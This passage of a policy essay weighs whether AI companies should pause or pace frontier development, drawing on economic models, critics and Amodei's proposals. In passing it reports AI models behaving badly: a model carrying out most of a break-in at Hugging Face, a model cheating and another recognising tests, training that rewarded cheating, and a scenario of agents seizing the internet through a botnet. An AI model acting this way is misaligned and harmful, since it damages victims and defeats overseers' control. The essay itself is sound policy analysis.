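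Because the main American rivals all signed, hiring an auditor should not put any of them behind the others, which removes part of the disadvantage Anthropic complained of in February. Yet a company could have all three and still release a dangerous model, and a signatory that ignored the accord would face no legal penalty. By Askell and colleagues' reasoning, companies that face no penalty for hurrying need some other reason to trust each other. Auditors could provide one by publishing their findings, which would show each company what the others were doing and give customers and regulators something to react to.

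### Why the commitments changed

The documents show that companies weakened many commitments while competition was intense, but they rarely show that competition was the reason. Zhu did not measure competition, and all seven companies had rivals throughout, so there is no group of developers without rivals to compare them with.

A company may also loosen a safety rule because of what it has learned from applying it. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main safety assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, and it admitted missing one deadline by three days. The longer interval is a weaker obligation, but it may produce better tests. It also suits a company that is short of time, and we cannot tell from the policy's text which consideration mattered more.

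Legal requirements have both weakened and strengthened companies' safety commitments. Microsoft doubled the time between updates to its framework and said it did so to match its regulatory obligations. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks. A year later, it published a separate framework to meet its legal duties, which covers harmful manipulation. Legal requirements seem to have brought back part of what the voluntary policy had dropped.

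The rules about disclosing changes have been less effective so far. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially changing a framework. Zhu examined eight revisions and found that companies did not fully disclose 60% of the changes in the three made before the law, and 67% in the five made after it. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made any difference. But a justification only has to explain why a company changed its framework, and Zhu recommends that the law also require a list of every material change and its direction.

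Competition is easiest to identify as a cause when companies name it themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But a company may blame its rivals for a decision it made to save money or launch sooner. Internal records would help to separate these explanations, as would comparing when companies weakened their rules with when rivals released better models. Anthropic's explanation deserves more weight than most because it exposed the company to obvious criticism, and because it fits the policy, in which the company kept a promise to delay when it was well ahead or when its rivals were careful too. A company that only wanted to save money would have had little reason to keep that promise.

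## Economic models of what a slowdown buys

The value of Anthropic's old promise to pause depends on what a delay would have achieved, which economists have recently tried to estimate. In their models, a long slowdown that binds every company removes most of the risk of catastrophe, while a slowdown by one company removes much less. The economists assume that safety research continues at its usual pace during the slowdown, which supporters of the market argument doubt.

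### How slowing down helps

The economist Li Gan gives the most detailed numbers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three companies going through a "takeoff period". This period starts with an AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

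Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. Capability research speeds up with more computing power, but doubling its speed takes four times as much. It also speeds up as the models improve, because they help with the research. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and every eight months of growth halves the danger of all later models.

The danger has two sources. A company that holds a capable model runs some risk every month that the model escapes its control. A company that trains a more capable model runs a further risk, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. The two combine as follows:

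hazard rate = (danger of holding + danger of advancing × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A slowdown helps only because companies know more about safety by the time they make each advance. They still have to make the same advances, and they hold dangerous models for months longer.

### From 18 months to 69

Gan assumes that when the three companies race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. These figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition in the model so that the companies would race at that speed. If a common rule instead gives all three the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint profits, the model produces a takeoff period of 69 months and a 5.8% chance of catastrophe. Neither pair of numbers is an estimate of what will happen.

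With Gan's values, the length of the takeoff period in months is

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 / research share in percent))

With a research share of 50%, the bracketed term is 2.83 and the takeoff period is 18 months. If the companies halve that share, the term rises only to 3.59 and the period to 22.1 months, because research speed depends on the square root of computing power and computing power keeps growing. For the takeoff period to reach 69 months, the research share would have to fall to about 0.06%.

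| Research share at all three companies | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the last row, the companies almost stop at first, covering only about an eighth of the distance in four years. By then they have 256 times as much computing power as at the start, so even a tiny share of it supports a lot of research, and they cover the second half of the distance in under five months. The common rule therefore works like a pause of several years followed by very rapid progress.

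In Gan's model, the sprint is no more dangerous than a steady climb because the danger depends on how far the companies go, not how fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that computing power and better methods could pile up during a pause and cause an explosive advance afterwards, leaving the world less time to adapt.

The case for such a long slowdown also depends on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the best common rule reduces it to 3.8%, with a research share of 0.72% and a takeoff period of about 48 months. The companies wait an extra two and a half years to remove 21 percentage points of risk, compared with an extra four and a quarter years to remove 69 points for the longer slowdown.

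### One company's restraint

Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points, which is what they lose by receiving their profits a month later. A racing company demands a reduction of

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percentage points

The first term is three times as large as in the common rule because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second term comes from the prize. A month's head start raises a company's odds against each of its two rivals by about 8%, and the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Without the prize, the companies would cut their research share to 0.33%, even though each would still ignore most of the danger it created.

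If one company adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. By the model's payoff formula, the chance that the company that slows down wins the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff drops by about a fifth despite the lower risk, while each rival's more than doubles. In this model, a unilateral pause would therefore reduce the risk somewhat but leave the company that paused worse off.

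Even the rivals' modest slowdown is not guaranteed. Gan finds that when one of three companies slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without winning it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

### Open publication and the White House Accord

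Companies would also slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, because each discovery would advance all three together. A company that did more research would also raise the danger of the frontier they shared, so it would weigh that danger against the benefit, as the common rule does.

Real publication would fall well short of this, because a company could keep a head start by publishing a few months late and could keep its best work secret. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too, and counts only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger of criminals using the findings.

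The White House Accord does not slow the race in this model, because it calls for controls and audits but lets each company choose its research share. Suppose the audits led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety. Safer progress would give the companies less reason to hold back, so they would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to 54%. If the companies also followed a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%.

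The prediction that companies would race faster is probably exaggerated. A company that used 75% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety would have none left to serve customers. The companies in the model can do this because their payoffs don't include revenue during the takeoff period, but real companies need revenue to cover their expenses. The model also doesn't address whether auditors would catch a dangerous system before it did harm, which is a major purpose of audits.

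### What companies do with the time

In the table above, a year's delay reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Safety research gets 5% of computing power throughout, and any computing power the companies take from capability research goes to serving customers. A year's delay could reduce the risk much more if they used that computing power for safety research instead, as Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

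In that paper's main plan, a company stops capability research, puts all its computing power into safety, and later resumes its original schedule. If it waits a year, its computing power quadruples, so it can follow the schedule with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and keep using the rest for safety. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the main example.

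But under the plan, customers get nothing for the first two years. A company with no customers needs somebody else to pay for its staff and chips, and investors may not want to. This is a serious practical objection, and it supports the view that revenue pays for safety work.

The plan also needs safety research to be productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Gan considers a regulator who promises both to keep the hazard rate near 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. Without safety research, the last model in the takeoff period would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the danger has to halve nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year, so it cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive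 as assumed.

Companies could instead give safety research more computing power without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period. The model includes customers' competition with safety researchers for chips, but omits the effect in Zuckerberg's argument, that customers give companies a reason to employ safety researchers. Both effects can occur at the same company.

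### When companies would slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other.

In this model, safety advances at a fixed speed, slower than the two companies can go. There is no danger while neither is ahead of safety. Once either gets ahead, a disaster can end both companies' profits, and the danger lasts until safety catches up, even if both companies stop. The companies care only about profits. They can race or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

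Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, so profits grow by 10% a year when both race. Safety advances at half of full speed, the companies discount future profits by 15% a year, and the hazard rate is constant whenever either company is ahead of safety. Measured in years of current profits, the two choices are worth

pacing together: 1 / (0.15 − 0.5 × 0.10) = 10

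racing together: 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + hazard rate)

They are equal when the hazard rate is 5% a year. Whether companies would actually pace themselves is a further question:

| Hazard rate while racing | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10 | Race |
| 7% a year | 8.3 | 10 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
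| 12% a year | 5.9 | 10 | Pace, if they start level with safety |

A company that goes at half speed for two years gives up one year of progress. If its rival slows down too, this costs the company 10% of its profits, which is worth it to avoid two years of danger if the hazard rate is above 5%. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down costs 20% of profits and is worthwhile only if the hazard rate is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, a company's best choice therefore depends on whether it trusts its rival to slow down too. At a hazard rate of 7%, for example, both companies would be better off if they both slowed down, but racing is still an equilibrium because neither gains by slowing down alone.

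That makes the result more hopeful than Gan's, since companies that care only about money may slow down without any rule. But they have to start early enough. With a hazard rate of 7%, two companies that had already got ahead of safety would pause only if safety could catch up within about 20 months. Otherwise they would keep racing, because they would lose growth by waiting and still not be safe soon enough.

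Faster safety research makes companies more willing to slow down. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, they would lose little growth by pacing, and the two cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%.

### Hidden progress

Companies often build models long before they release them, so a company could promise to pace itself, race in secret and reveal its lead only when it released a product. Its rival would then start racing too, but would never catch up.

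Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long such a delay can be before pacing breaks down. With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 5.5% a year, pacing lasts only if companies can hide their progress for no more than about a year. At 7%, the limit is nearly five years, because a secret race is more likely to end in disaster before the cheating company can benefit from its lead. Above 10%, the delay makes no difference. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, so the September 2026 pledges to admit them could help sustain pacing as well as check safety.

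This version of the economic model assumes that a company's secret work is harmless until the company releases the result. But an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face. If unreleased AI models are dangerous too, a company that cheats faces the risk sooner, which should make cheating somewhat less attractive.

### If the slowdown also slows safety research

Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows by the same amount every month, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a fixed speed. Because safety progress does not depend on sales in either model, neither tests the market argument's last premise, that a pause would weaken the incentive to do safety work.

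Gan finds that without the assumption that companies learn about safety, racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Slowing down would mean taking the same dangerous steps with no more knowledge, and holding dangerous models for longer along the way.

Safety research would more plausibly continue during a slowdown, but at a slower pace. Gan does not calculate what happens if learning slows only under a slowdown, but putting slower learning into the paper's hazard formula gives approximate answers. In the model, racing with learning at its usual speed leads to catastrophe 75% of the time.

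| Speed of safety learning during the slowdown | 30-month takeoff period | 69-month takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 47% | 6% |
| Two-thirds of usual | 74% | 20% |
| Half of usual | 86% | 39% |

A slowdown that adds a year stops being useful if safety learning falls to about two-thirds of its usual speed, and it is worse than racing if learning falls further. The much longer slowdown stays useful until learning falls to about 30% of its usual speed. The market argument is therefore a stronger objection to a short pause than to a long one, provided that market pressure accounts for a large share of safety progress.

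Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. On that assumption, companies that cut all of their safety computing during a slowdown would be in the situation shown in the table's last row. If they instead gave safety 25% of the computing power that capability research no longer used, safety learning would be about 1.6 times as fast as usual. A rule that limited capability research without setting a minimum for safety computing would leave this choice to the companies.

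The same concern applies to Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed while the companies race, but at only a fifth when they slow down, because they have less reason to pay for it. Pacing together is then worth 7.7 years of profits instead of 10, and the companies prefer it only when the hazard rate is above 8%, up from 5%.

Gan's slowdown also depends on customers. Computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months, and about 95% of it serves customers. Someone has to pay for the chips, so the common rule assumes that the market for AI booms for years even though the AI hardly improves. Such a market would preserve the commercial incentive to make products reliable during the slowdown. Without it, computing power would grow more slowly, and the later sprint would be slower too.

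### An early pause or a late one

A year of safety research may also be worth more at some times than at others. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish between what people learn about a technology's dangers by scaling it up and what they learn by having more time to study it. A pause stops only the first kind of learning.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who knows less than the company and does not share its aims. In their model, the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. The cap could fall to zero after bad news, which would pause development, but the regulator would not commit to a pause of fixed length. They do not estimate what the cap should be for AI.

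Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after companies build the first system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with the research. Until then, they have to work on weaker systems that may differ from it. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower as the easier problems ran out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

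Bostrom judges when to launch superintelligence only by the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. On those numbers, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. Waiting can be better still, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20% and another year of research would cut it to 18%. The chance of a good outcome would rise from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But at Bostrom's assumed death rate of one in 40 a year, about 2.5% of people would die before they could benefit, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out.

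The 2.5% death rate seems too high for judging a short delay. By Bostrom's own figure, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of a world population of around 8 billion. He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now. At 0.8%, the extra year in the example is clearly worth taking.

Bostrom's results would change much more if he counted future generations. Extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay of a few years would do them very little harm. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on that view if they reduced the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

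Gan's numbers lend some support to a late pause, because three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. But a company would have to stop just when it was closest to winning. Bostrom thinks company leaders or governments may be freer to pause at that point than to slow the race now. That seems optimistic if a rival is only a few months behind.

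## Arguments for and against a pause

Economic models of a slowdown assume that researchers can use the extra time and that somebody can enforce the limits. Many opponents of a pause doubt one of these assumptions, and they can do so without trusting the market to make AI safe. Supporters disagree among themselves about how much to slow down and whether one company should do so before the others.

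### Whether researchers need stronger models

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that a pause would leave alignment researchers with little to correct. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause would limit researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, and Belrose thought developers could already align those models quite well. Belrose points to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They mostly wrote theory, which in Belrose's view did very little to help anyone align later models.

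Decker goes further in *AI Alignment is the Default* and argues that alignment research is capability research, because both consist of fixing particular faults in a working system. Engineers learn to prevent aeroplane crashes by studying aeroplanes, but they couldn't do the same for flying saucers because nobody has built one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees with Belrose that a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

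The evidence from deployed models supports him. Researchers don't need a stronger model to study GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating or Astra's ability to recognise tests. One of Decker's readers similarly replies in the comments that the plan Decker attacks would slow companies down only once they had very capable systems, which researchers would then study.

Existing models may not be enough for safety research for long, though. A method that makes Astra honest could fail on a much more capable successor, and nobody would find out during a pause. Belrose's objection therefore seems weak against a pause of a year or two, but it gets stronger as the pause lengthens and researchers run out of things to learn from existing models.

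Another reader identifies a disagreement that more time would not settle. Both sides expect future models to behave much like today's. Decker thinks today's models basically do what people want, while his critics think they often don't.

Belrose doubted that a model could hide bad aims during training. Developers can inspect and alter every connection inside a model, and the standard training method adjusts all of them to improve the model's score. Belrose therefore expected training to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the plan would not improve the score. But training can only discourage what the score penalises, and one of OpenAI's training runs rewarded cheating.

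### What happens when a pause ends

Like Bostrom, Belrose fears a sudden leap in capability when a pause ends. If governments stopped companies from training better models but let chipmakers keep improving chips, Belrose assumes the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a ten-year pause, the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing power. Companies could start using all of it at once, and Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from leaps like this.

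On the same assumption, a one-year pause would raise computing power per dollar by only about 32%. The build-up would be larger if companies kept buying chips and building data centres during the pause. At the growth rate Gan assumes, they would have four times as much computing power after a year, so even a short pause could end in a jump.

Governments could lift the limit in stages or restrict new chips as well. Decker's first commenter says the plan Decker criticises would monitor and regulate all newly made AI hardware. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage a careful exit and points out that restricting chips is harder than restricting training because many other industries use chips. Comments on Belrose's essay describe a milder version of the problem, in which progress gradually returns part of the way to its old trend, so powerful AI arrives later but people have less time during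 the most dangerous stage.

### Whether a pause would end at all

Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett for the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI by law for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments sometimes extend temporary bans. Germany's leaders intended their 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

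A pause in AI development might be especially hard to end. If companies could resume only after proving that their systems were safe, they might wait for decades, because the system people fear most is one that hides its aims even under close examination. Meanwhile, computing power would accumulate, so lifting the pause would look more dangerous every year.

Enforcement would also become more intrusive. As chips and methods improve, more people can afford to train a capable model, so governments would have to watch more people. Barnett thought that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades might require a worldwide police state, whose political effects could outlast the ban.

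These are reasons to avoid an indefinite pause, but Barnett was unsure whether a brief one would do more harm than good. A law imposing a pause could expire automatically unless legislators renewed it, though they might renew it every time out of fear.

The difficulty of proving safety also counts against Barnett's conclusion. If nobody can tell whether a system is hiding its aims, a company that resumes work on a fixed date accepts the risk that it is. Barnett was willing to accept that risk partly because, in 2023, the arguments for expecting catastrophe were abstract and not based on how real systems behaved. The break-in at Hugging Face has since provided evidence from real systems, though it falls well short of showing that a model had been concealing a plan.

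### Rivals who keep working

Belrose assumed that no realistic pause would cover every country. Countries outside it would invest more in AI to get ahead, and the least cautious researchers would move there or work for them remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries could rent computing power abroad. Frontier development would then pass to people who cared less about safety.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty would prevent this. There were five recognised nuclear states when governments ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more states have acquired nuclear weapons since. The article attributes the restraint of most American allies more to American military protection than to the treaty. Four more nuclear states in over fifty years is arguably a good result, but an AI treaty might have to do better, because a single country that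 secretly built superintelligence could make everyone else's restraint pointless.

Supporters of an international pause often complain that critics argue against a different proposal. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a supporter who keeps proposing that the United States and China both stop training new models. His opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat, and wishes they could discuss those possibilities instead.

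The proposal Alexander has in mind is Plan A, part of a scenario called *AI 2040*. He contributed some of the writing, and in *Introducing Plan A* he calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would:

- forbid rapid progress driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived in about 2040 instead of within a few years
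- make frontier training centres publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques
- let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.

Decker opposes Plan A, as he does other pauses, because he thinks trailing companies would catch up. He thinks today's leading companies are at least reasonably concerned about safety and that their replacements might not be. A commenter objects that Plan A would slow everyone, but this doesn't fully answer Decker, because a company that is behind could keep improving until it reached the common limit. The plan is meant to bring several companies to that limit, because its supporters fear what one company or one president might do with sole control of superintelligence.

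If the agreement then collapsed, the companies would start racing again from nearly the same point, and close races are the most dangerous kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Plan A could therefore leave the world in more danger than before if it lasted only a few years and produced little useful research.

### Opposing a pause without trusting the market

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with a contributor to Anima Labs called antra, who also distrusts the market but opposes a pause. The interviewer, who favoured a pause, asked whether antra believed that companies would fix their models after each incident and that things would generally go well. "No," antra replied, adding that there would be more incidents and that companies would not respond sanely. The two agreed that AI was advancing too fast, but antra thought a pause would make things worse.

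The first reason is the reward for cheating. Weapons of mass destruction have few everyday uses, and a country must let others know it has them to benefit, but an AI system can enrich its owner in secret. antra expects any limit on training to hold for three or four years at most.

Covert training would also be easier than it looks. antra believes that a huge amount of untracked computing power already exists. Few people outside the frontier companies look for cheaper ways to train powerful models, because they expect those companies to get there first. If a ban held the frontier companies back, it would become worthwhile for everyone else to look.

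Politics worries antra just as much. Lobbyists and industries threatened by AI would rush to shape the rules, and politicians would find it almost impossible to end the pause. AI systems might also come to treat people as adversaries if people organised the world around containing them.

The estimate of three or four years is only antra's judgment. If it is right, a one-year delay would fit comfortably within that time, but the longest slowdown in Gan's model, which adds more than four years to the takeoff period, would probably break down before it ended.

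antra also describes regulation as a bad bet. Even if there is a 50% chance of good rules after an incident, there is a 50% chance of rules that permanently damage alignment work. Whether this bet is bad depends on the danger of doing nothing. Suppose good rules would halve the risk of catastrophe and bad rules would add 10 percentage points:

| Risk without new rules | Risk with good rules | Risk with bad rules | Average if each is equally likely |
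|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

On these numbers, the bet is worth taking if the risk without rules is above 20%. antra accepts that someone pessimistic enough would take it.

antra adds that a single real weakness is enough to make a pause infeasible. That is too strong. If a secret laboratory broke the agreement after three years, other researchers would still have had three years to work on alignment.

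Part of the disagreement is about values. antra would count some futures as good even if humans had lost power, provided life and many kinds of minds survived. antra also hopes that benevolent AI systems will quickly take over much of politics. Someone who regards the loss of human control as a disaster has more reason to risk slowing down. The interviewer became more wary of a pause, but still wanted governments to prepare a detailed plan before a serious incident forced them to improvise.

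### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down in his September essay. First, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones involved there, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

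A commenter quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* draws a different lesson from the break-in, comparing such tests to locking a violent drunk in a liquor shop. The commenter thinks models in ordinary use avoid situations that would lead them to misbehave, so the test is weak evidence about their goals. This may be right, and it would be a reason to redesign the tests. But criminals or careless companies could put a model in an equally bad situation, and the victim would suffer the same damage whatever the model's goals were.

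In July, 1,224 employees of the frontier companies had already asked the American government, in an open letter, to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is also the last premise of the counterargument.

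Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give its embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to what they could verify. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but he does not estimate by how much.

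Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely.

Amodei also defends competition, but his argument is about employees, while Zuckerberg's is about customers. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Pressure from recruits could address dangers that customers never see, because AI researchers know much more than customers about what happens inside a laboratory. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates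 may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. So far, the evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account.

### What the law would require

The November essay proposes a law based on five principles. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes them, they are:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
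2. Independent testers must examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies must wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies must meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The fourth principle would have little effect at today's pace but a large one if AI began building its own successors quickly. If each model could build the next in a week, a company could go through 52 generations in a year without a wait, about five with a 60-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. If each generation took four months to build, the wait would reduce the number from three a year to about two. A regulator could also extend the wait, which would give people more time to study each model but is open to Barnett's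 objection that temporary limits tend to grow.

The rule has gaps. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei as applying the wait to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might take many small steps, each below the threshold. It could also keep using the previous model for research during the wait. Anthropic's version exempts safety work, and if Decker and Belrose are even partly right that alignment and capability research overlap, companies could do a good deal of capability research under that exemption. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, but they would need a clear definition of safety work.

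Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as an employee since mid-October. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says the 14-day wait could become longer.

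Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic may be starting cautiously, but one would also expect this gap if the company were willing to wait longer provided its rivals had to as well. Amodei considers even six weeks a "very substantial" delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article also says Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

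Some critics want much more, including Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams reports. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standard is still woefully inadequate, so getting other companies to copy it is too small a benefit to justify speeding up the race. Anthropic is also still racing. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that it released two new frontier models in November, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI say they plan to moderate their pace rather than stop.

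A law may have a better chance from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill. But President Trump could veto a bill.

### Whether the rules would protect today's leaders

Suspicion of Anthropic's motives predates both essays. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the businesses they are supposed to restrain.

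Others have made similar charges since. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues in Freedom Bunker's article that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut newcomers out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the questions of who would choose the embedded evaluators and whether companies that agree to slow down together would break antitrust law. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times described the September proposal as a way to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies".

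The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects that Anthropic's talk of a pause is marketing. When the company earlier said it wanted the option of a pause, his article *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* described this as rhetoric that required no sacrifice and was well timed for the company's share sale. Anthropic has since gone public, and Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. That rise is poor evidence of motive, since investors may have liked the prospect of fewer accidents, or the shares may have been recovering from a bad first week.

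Alexander finds the suspicions implausible. Many experts with no stake in a big AI company are just as worried, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, and Yoshua Bengio. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The executives also gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Altman called for government regulation in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI.

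This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, particularly in Amodei's case, but it does not show that the rules would be fair. A sincere executive may still prefer rules that suit his own company, and Le Pogam's complaint about the cost of compliance would apply whatever Amodei believed.

The charge also conflicts with Decker's objection. Decker opposes a slowdown because the leading companies would lose their lead, while Le Pogam opposes regulation because it would protect them. Each could be right about a different kind of rule, since a limit on how fast the most advanced models improve mainly restrains the companies that have them, whereas a long list of required tests and reports is easiest for a rich company to comply with. Legislators could make such requirements less favorable to the leaders by exempting companies well behind the frontier and having a public body, rather than the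 developers, appoint the evaluators.

### Whether one company should stop first

People who want a global pause disagree about what to do without one. Alexander has written against a strategy he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if their rivals continue, and countries that take it seriously must restrict AI even if others race ahead. Employees who share the concern must resign, including those who work on alignment.

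According to Mowshowitz, Alexander supports Plan A but expects it to fail. If it does, then in many of the futures that turn out well, careful people inside the companies will have kept the risk down without an agreement, which Alexander calls Plan C. Plan C is more likely to end badly if those people have all resigned.

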